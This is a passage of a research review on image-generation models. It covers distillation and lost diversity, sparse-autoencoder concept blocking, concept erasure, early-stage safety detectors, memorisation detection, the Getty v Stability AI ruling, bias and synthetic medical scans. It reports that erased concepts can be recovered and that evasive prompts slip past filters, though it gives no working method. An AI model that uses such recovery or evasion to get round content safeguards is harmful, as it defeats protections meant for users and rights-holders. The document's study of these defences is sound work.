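Google names the language model behind each of its Nano Banana image models but discloses little else about how they work. The architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) says only that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for Nano Banana 2, likewise refers them to Gemini 3 Flash. Nano Banana 2.1, which Google released in October 2026, runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Google,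 görsel üretimde yeni bir çerçeve sunan "Nano Banana 2.1" modelini duyurdu* (2026). None of this explains how the models generate pixels, and *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* describes Nano Banana 2 as a transformer with an "undisclosed rendering model".

Black Forest Labs is the most open of the four large makers considered here. Many studies use its FLUX.1-dev, a rectified-flow transformer, because the weights are public, but the company has not released the weights of its Pro version. Midjourney's models are proprietary, and the company appears to have published no technical description of them.

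| Maker | Recent system | Disclosed method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Undisclosed (autoregressive in 2025) |
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | Gemini-based, rendering undisclosed |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev | Diffusion (rectified flow), public weights |
| Midjourney | Midjourney | Undisclosed |

A mixed system might use a language model to plan the picture and a diffusion model to render it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 plans the composition and works out where objects go before it generates any pixels, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. If a diffusion model then did the drawing, the layout would already be partly settled at t = 1. Findings about early steps might then describe how the diffusion model carries out a plan made earlier, in a part of the system that nobody outside the company has studied.

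### Distillation to a few steps

Even a system that uses diffusion may not take the many small steps that most studies examine. Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to do in one to four steps what a slower model, the teacher, does in dozens. In Tang and colleagues' tests of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the teacher runs the denoiser 56 times (twice at each of 28 steps, for guidance), while the student runs it four times.

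This changes what the network computes as well as how often it runs. In the two-value example, suppose generation starts at x = 80 with σ = 80. The ideal denoiser predicts about 0.01, nearly the average of −1 and +1, and later steps determine which of the two values is produced. A one-step student has no later steps, so it must output something close to +1 or −1. Its output is a finished image rather than an average of possible images, so the theory that interprets a denoiser's output in terms of averages and scores no longer describes it.

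Tang and colleagues studied students trained by distribution matching. The training procedure adds noise to the student's images and compares two scores for them, one from the frozen teacher and one from an extra model fitted to the student's own output. The difference shows how to move the student's images towards what the teacher would make. In theory this minimises the average of

log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

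over the student's images. A student that always produces +1, when the teacher produces both values equally often, scores only log 2, or 0.69. A student that sometimes produces a value the teacher never makes scores infinity. Omitting kinds of image therefore costs much less than making an implausible one, and such students tend to give similar pictures for different starting noise.

Tang and colleagues tested where the variety disappears by replacing the student's first step with the teacher's steps over the same range of noise, then using the student for the remaining steps. They made ten images for each of 100 prompts and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs, using the image-recognition model DINOv3. The replacement raised average diversity from 0.214 to 0.312, and diversity rose for 98 of the 100 prompts. Replacing the first step alone gave 91% of the gain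 from replacing more steps. The match between image and prompt hardly changed until they replaced later steps as well.

Tang and colleagues get a similar result without running the teacher during generation, by using constants that they switch on only in the first step. They trained the constants to make the student's first step end where the teacher's steps would have ended. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this took 72,192 numbers, about 0.004% of the model's size, and raised diversity to 0.294. For a four-step version of FLUX.1-dev, diversity rose by 48.3%. The constants are the same for every prompt and starting noise, so they can't contain the missing variety, and the student's frozen weights must still be able to respond to differences in the noise.

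An earlier study, *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025), reached much the same conclusion. It found that distillation compresses into one step the variety that the original model creates over many early steps. Using the original model for the first step restored the variety, and skipping the distilled model's first step was a compromise that required less computation.

These results suggest that the early stage survives distillation in a compressed form. If the student spaces its steps as in Yamamoto and colleagues' run, its first step ends at about t = 0.9, where their oracle could already answer many questions about the finished picture. Repairing the first step is enough to restore variety, but the later steps may also lose some. The mixture of teacher and student produced more varied images than the full teacher, which scored 0.269, so it did more than recover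 the variety lost in distillation. This may be because the teacher's later steps use strong guidance, which makes images more alike, while the student's don't.

Diversity is also a single number for the whole image, so it doesn't show whether the first step settles the layout, the palette or the identity of the object. Neither study measured when each of these is settled. *DifFRACT* measured the influence of the text in FLUX.1-schnell, another four-step model, and found that it falls steeply from the first step to the last, so there is still some division between early and late steps.

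Findings about a model's directions and features may carry over between its original and distilled versions, even when findings about what happens in the early, middle and late steps don't. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* reports that Concept Sliders trained on a distilled model also work on the original without retraining. Similarly, Surkov and colleagues could reuse features from SDXL Turbo in SDXL.

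Prompt switching is the most direct way to draw up such a timetable, but it can give only a coarse one for a distilled model. A four-step model has only three points between steps at which the prompt can change, so a property that the 50-step version settles anywhere between steps 15 and 25 would fall between two neighbouring points. A one-step model has no such points, so researchers have to look between its layers for any order in which properties are settled.

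## What this understanding offers safety and trust

The company behind an image model may want to stop it from drawing nudity, a copyrighted character or the style of an artist who objects. Retraining on a cleaned dataset would cost too much, so most removal methods fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further until it no longer draws the unwanted concept. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that correspond to a concept, then blocks those features during generation, without changing the model's weights.

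### Blocking a concept's features

Cywiński and Deja trained two SAEs on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for styles and one for objects, each on the activations of a single block. Both SAEs learned from all 50 denoising steps together, without receiving the noise level. To find a concept's features, the researchers score every feature at each step:

score = share of all activation on images with the concept − share on other images

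A feature that supplies 4% of all activation for cartoons and 0.1% for other images scores 0.039. Most features score near zero. The method selects only the highest-scoring features, about two per object on average.

During generation, whenever a selected feature's coefficient f exceeds μ, its average on images of the concept, the method replaces f with γμf, where γ is a negative number. For example, with γ = −1, μ = 2 and f = 3, the new coefficient is −6. Blocking therefore pushes the activations in the opposite direction instead of just switching the feature off.

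The table compares SAeUron with two fine-tuning methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects that uses classifiers to evaluate the images. "Removed" is the percentage of images in which the classifier no longer detects the unwanted concept, and the other columns give the percentage in which it still recognises other content.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
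|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

SAeUron is clearly the best of the three for styles. For objects, SalUn is better on every measure, and blocking an object with SAeUron also spoiled the style in almost a quarter of the images.

Another experiment by Cywiński and Deja suggests a reason. They trained a simple classifier to name the object from a few SAE features. The selected features worked best, but the same number of randomly chosen features still did much better than guessing. Information about an object is therefore spread over many features, so blocking two of them can leave some of that information in place. *SAEmnesia* (2025) also describes concepts in these models as distributed and entangled, and trains its SAE with labelled concepts.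 *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that keeps the features of different concepts apart.

SAeUron slows generation by about 10%, but needs far less memory to set up than fine-tuning (2.8 GB, compared with 30.8 GB for SalUn). One SAE also works for many concepts. When removing six styles one after another, SAeUron preserved other content better than the methods it was compared with. It was less accurate for concepts missing from the SAE's training data. The test model had also been fine-tuned on exactly these styles and objects, which may have separated the concepts more cleanly than in an ordinary model.

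The block works only while the SAE is running, because the original weights still contain the concept. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers little protection once the weights are public, since anyone can run them without the SAE. Cywiński and Deja also warn that people could use the same method to promote harmful content instead of blocking it.

### Erased or only avoided

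Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the concept may survive in them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, in which the model steers away from the concept but could still draw it, from removal, in which the model loses the ability to draw it.

They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first prompted for each erased concept directly, then tried to recover it in several ways. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead gives the percentage in which it recognised an unrelated concept named in the prompt.

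| Method | Asked plainly | One recovery test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when the model is prompted directly for the removed concept. They differ on the recovery test, and the three that resist it best also damage unrelated concepts the most.

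UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. It makes sense that this would mostly change how the model responds to a word and leave the rest of the denoiser able to draw the concept. Basu and colleagues' prompt swaps had the same limit, since they showed where an artist's name takes effect but not where the model stores the artist's style.

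Success in one test also doesn't guarantee success in another. After erasure with STEREO, the model never showed the concept when prompted for it directly, but the concept appeared in 6.3% of images in one recovery test and 21.2% in a second. With gradient ascent, the rate rose from 0.6% to 6.5% in another test. These tests can prove that a concept remains in the model but not that it is gone, because the next test may recover it.

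SAeUron was not among the seven methods, but Cywiński and Deja report that one of the attacks Lu and colleagues used barely reduced its removal rate, while the fine-tuned models became much worse at removal. This is encouraging, but STEREO's results show that a single attack is a weak test. SAeUron's design makes it an avoidance method in Lu and colleagues' terms.

### Stopping a generation early

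Another approach leaves the concept in the model and stops generations that are likely to depict it. A filter that checks finished pictures can block an image only after the model has run every step. Much of an image's content is readable early, so a detector could stop the run sooner.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, CSTI, that uses the two runs classifier-free guidance already requires. CSTI subtracts a layer's activations in the run without the prompt from those in the run with it. For each channel, it then computes the mean and the root mean square of these differences over all locations. If the differences at four locations are 2, −2, 2 and −2, the mean is 0 but the root mean square is 2, because it measures size regardless of sign. Detection was 85.9% with means alone, 82.6% with root mean squares alone and 94.5% with both.

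CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then makes one decision with a linear classifier. Each classifier was trained on only 144 examples of the unwanted content and 256 harmless ones.

In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to build one detector for many generators, whose latents differ in shape and meaning. For each generator, they fit a linear formula that turns latents into a rough picture of 128 by 128 pixels. They then blur the picture to remove high frequencies, which are mostly noise at that stage, and pass the result to a shared image classifier. Training starts with nearly clean pictures and gradually adds noisier ones.

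The third detector, part of Alibaba's *InGuard* system (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines the predicted clean latent about halfway through generation.

| Detector | Acts after | Errors | Saved on a stopped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 15 of 50 steps | Misses 4 to 8% of unsafe prompts, with 5% false alarms | 61 to 72% of the time |
| FlowGuard, generators seen in training | 20 of 50 steps | Misses 7 to 12% of unsafe images | 60% of steps |
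| FlowGuard, new generators | 20 of 50 steps | Misses 13 to 35% of unsafe images | 60% of steps |
| InGuard's detector | 44 to 50% of steps | F1 score 0.3 to 1.7 points below a check of the finished image | 50 to 56% of steps |

The F1 score combines the share of unsafe images that a detector catches with the share of the images it flags that are unsafe. Yang and colleagues report that FlowGuard improves F1 by more than 30% over existing detectors, but those detectors had not been trained on noisy images, and one of them flagged every image as unsafe. FlowGuard's weakest results were for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it missed about a third of the unsafe images.

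A false alarm rate of 5% can also mean that most of the stopped requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe. CSTI would stop about 95 of the unsafe requests and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 84% of the stopped requests would be harmless. Stopping the unsafe requests early would save less than 1% of the service's total computation, so the saving matters mainly for a service that receives many unsafe requests.

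The rate also depends on how close a harmless prompt is to the forbidden subject. After the researchers adapted CSTI with 200 examples of harmless prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones, it wrongly stopped 5.3% of such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

CSTI already caught 88% of nudity prompts and 85% of violent ones from step 5 alone, but this does not show that the picture was settled by then. The two runs differ because of the prompt, and Li and colleagues count a prompt as unsafe whether or not it produces an unsafe image, so the detector may mostly be detecting differences between prompts. InGuard's first stage supports this interpretation, because a small classifier on the text encoder's output graded sexual content correctly for 93 to 94% of prompts before denoising began. But InGuard was tested on different prompts, few of which were deliberate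 attempts to evade a filter. In Li and colleagues' tests, which included many such attempts, three existing prompt filters caught only 25 to 43% on average.

CSTI also needs the run without the prompt, so it would have to be changed to work with distilled models that omit guidance. Detectors such as FlowGuard and the one in InGuard don't have this limitation.

*Concept Corrector* (2025) checks the intermediate picture at t = 0.8 and t = 0.4 and, if it finds the unwanted concept, corrects the rest of the generation instead of stopping it. If the check raises a false alarm, the user gets a changed picture rather than a refusal.

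### Finding copied training images

Diffusion models mostly make new images, but they can memorise some training images, especially those that appear many times in the dataset. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) first showed this on a large scale. According to the summary in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), the researchers targeted captions of heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion. They also trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, generated about 1.05 million images, and found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.6% of the dataset.

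Removing duplicates from the training set did not end the problem. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, also extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4. He found that some outputs reproduce most of a training image but vary part of it, so a comparison of whole images can miss them.

A company can't compare every new picture with billions of training images, so a signal inside the generation would help. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses the strength of the prompt's effect, which is the size of

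ε̂(with prompt) − ε̂(without prompt)

An ordinary prompt fits many pictures, so at an early step the model predicts a clean image that is a blurry average, only slightly different from what it would predict without a prompt. If the model has memorised one picture for a caption, its early prediction with that caption is already close to that picture.

A difference d between two predicted clean values corresponds to a difference of (α/σ)d between the noise estimates. If α = 0.28, σ = 0.96 and the prediction for a pixel without a prompt is 0, an ordinary prompt might move that prediction to 0.1, changing the noise estimate by 0.03. A prompt that reproduces a memorised picture in which the pixel is 0.8 would change it by 0.23, or eight times as much. Wen and colleagues report detecting memorisation with high precision from only a few generations and steps per prompt. They can also score how much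 each word contributes, so a user could rephrase the prompt.

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) gives this a mathematical basis by proving a lower bound on the probability that the prediction with the prompt reproduces the training latent at the first step. The bound is stronger when the model's training loss on that image and caption is lower.

Later work confirms that early steps are best for detection, but only for models with prompts. *JaRS* (2026), which also locates the copied region within a picture, tested ten steps spread across a 50-step generation. In three text-to-image models, copied and ordinary generations were easiest to tell apart at the earliest steps. In a diffusion transformer without prompts, where the copied part was a small watermark, the best result came at step 30. The AUROC there was 0.984, meaning that a copied generation scored higher than an ordinary one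 98.4% of the time. This figure may be slightly optimistic because *JaRS* used the same data to choose the step.

The later peak has two plausible causes. First, without a caption, nothing singles out the memorised content at the start, which fits Dodson and colleagues' finding that copying in models without prompts arises at middle noise levels. Second, a small watermark is a fine detail, and those emerge late.

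Other recent detectors differ mainly in when they act:

- *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) gives a verdict without running the denoising steps, and reports better detection than earlier methods of this kind when few false alarms are acceptable.
- *Broken Memories* (2026) gives a verdict at each step, so that the sampler can intervene during the generation.
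- *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the 18 steps of a generation as a sequential statistical test.

The third approach addresses the false alarms that accumulate over repeated checks. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate at each of 18 steps would raise at least one false alarm in about 60% of ordinary generations if the steps were independent. Neighbouring steps are closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. The study counts an image as memorised if its similarity to a training image is above 0.9, and as new if it is below 0.5. It offers no guarantee for images in between, which people would probably dispute most.

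The evidence also relies heavily on a small set of known examples. Both *Broken Memories* and the log-probability study used 500 prompts already known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce copies. Good results on these prompts don't show how many unknown copies a detector would miss.

### Does a model contain its training images?

The High Court in London faced a legal version of this question in Getty Images v Stability AI, decided on 4 November 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had imported, possessed or dealt with an article that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an "infringing copy".

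The court rejected this claim. According to the law firm CMS, the court accepted that an AI model can in principle be an "article", but found that Stable Diffusion did not embody infringing copies of Getty's works. In Mondaq's summary, the judge reasoned that a model stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy. Getty won only on a narrow trade mark point, over generated images that showed its watermarks.

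The copyright ruling may still change. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, describing the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model as a novel and important point of law (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, National Archives). Mondaq reports that she refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks and made clear that the court had not decided the abandoned training claim. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

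The extraction experiments don't contradict the ruling, but they make it less clear what it means for a model to "contain" an image. Stable Diffusion's weights hold no image files, but for a small number of heavily duplicated images, the weights and the right caption are enough to produce a near copy. No experiment has shown this for the great majority of training images. Measurements can help decide whether the ability to reproduce an image counts as having a copy of it, but they can't settle the question, because it is a legal one.

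### Social bias

If a prompt asks for a person and nine in ten images show the same gender, a service can measure the imbalance by counting. Finding the features behind it offers a way to correct it without retraining the model. Shi and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with DiffLens, the sparse-autoencoder method that Zaleska and colleagues compared with their own.

If the target in that comparison was an even split, DiffLens cut the share of images showing the more common gender from about 90% to about 53%. It also nearly eliminated the age imbalance, but reduced the imbalance in race by less than a third.

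Changing the proportions by adjusting these features doesn't show that the features cause the bias. They may control an attribute well even though its imbalance comes from the training images, the text encoder or other layers. Proportions also leave out much of what people mean by bias. A model could show equal numbers of men and women as doctors and still draw the women younger than the men. To check for that, researchers would have to measure what else changes when they adjust a feature. They would also have to choose a target proportion, since an even split, the share in the population and the share in a profession can all differ.

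### Synthetic medical scans

Hospitals and researchers could use synthetic scans to train other systems when real scans are scarce or private, but a convincing scan with the wrong anatomy could do harm. In *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, Dey and Saikia (2026) trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images and tried to explain its output by linking it to real scans.

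The study used prototype networks, which learn a set of typical image patches, called prototypes, from real scans and measure how closely each part of a new image resembles them. The explanation for a synthetic scan is a list of the prototypes the scan most resembles. Three such networks scored 0.097, 0.142 and 0.153 for faithfulness, which the study presents as evidence that explanations can make these models more trustworthy.

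The score is hard to interpret. For m prototypes, the formula is

faithfulness = (1/m) Σ (influence of prototype j × its correlation with the image)

The influences add up to 1 and no correlation exceeds 1, so the score is at most 1/m, where m is the number of prototypes. With ten prototypes, a perfect explanation would score 0.1. A score of 0.153 is possible only with six or fewer. Networks with different numbers of prototypes would therefore have different maximum scores.

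A more basic problem is that the prototype networks are separate models applied to the finished scan, so resemblance to a real patch doesn't show that the diffusion model used that patch. To test that, Dey and Saikia could have left certain scans out of the training set and checked whether the output changed as the explanation predicted.

The synthetic scans scored well for quality, with an FID of 1.39. But a model that copied its training scans would also get an excellent FID, and copying is a serious risk with patients' data. The study covers only one type of image and includes no test with clinicians. For medical use, a check for copied patient scans and a trial of whether the synthetic scans improve diagnosis would give more reason for trust than these explanations do.

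### Whether safety needs mechanistic understanding

One view is that nobody should trust an image model without knowing how it works inside. The opposing view is that output tests, filters and provenance marks (watermarks or signed records of an image's origin) are enough to deal with most harms.

The argument for the second view is strong for images, because the harm is usually in the picture itself. A filter can recognise a violent picture without any information about the network that made it, so it also works for models whose makers disclose nothing. If the harm is deception, a reliable mark identifying synthetic pictures addresses it directly, but it doesn't help with pictures that are harmful even when everyone knows they are synthetic.

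*InGuard* comes closest to directly comparing safeguards inside the model with filters outside it. Without protection, 44–57% of the images five models made from its test prompts were safe. Conventional filters on the prompt and the finished picture raised this to 97.0–98.8%, and InGuard raised it to 97.9–98.8%. Working inside the model therefore added little safety, but InGuard blocked or altered 3–5% of harmless requests, compared with 9–11% for the outside filters.

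Even that advantage may not come from working inside the model, since InGuard modifies many risky prompts so that they give a safe picture, while the outside system could only refuse, and the two used different thresholds. InGuard also doesn't depend on understanding the network. Its detector is an ordinary classifier trained on labelled latents, and it would work just as well if nobody could explain what it responds to.

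Testing outputs can't rule out rare failures, even when the model has filters. If 3,000 random test prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. At that rate, the 3 billion images that OpenAI reports for its generator would include 3 million failures. The calculation also assumes that users write prompts like those in the test, but people who want forbidden images don't. Lu and colleagues found that a model that failed 4% of the time when asked plainly failed 71% of the time under a determined attempt.

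Mechanistic understanding could in principle improve on this by showing that the network has no remaining way to draw the concept, but no current method comes close. The sparse autoencoders described earlier leave much of the activations unexplained, SAeUron's block leaves the concept in the weights, and Lu and colleagues found surviving concepts by testing the network's behaviour rather than by looking inside it.

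For services that control their own models, filters and thorough testing are therefore the better-supported protection against harmful content today. Internal signals are most useful when the finished image isn't enough to identify a problem, as with copied training images, or when they reduce wrongful refusals. Understanding matters most for models with public weights, because users can remove any filter or add-on. A convincing demonstration would be to take several models fine-tuned to erase a concept and predict from their internals which ones will still produce it, before anyone tries to recover it.
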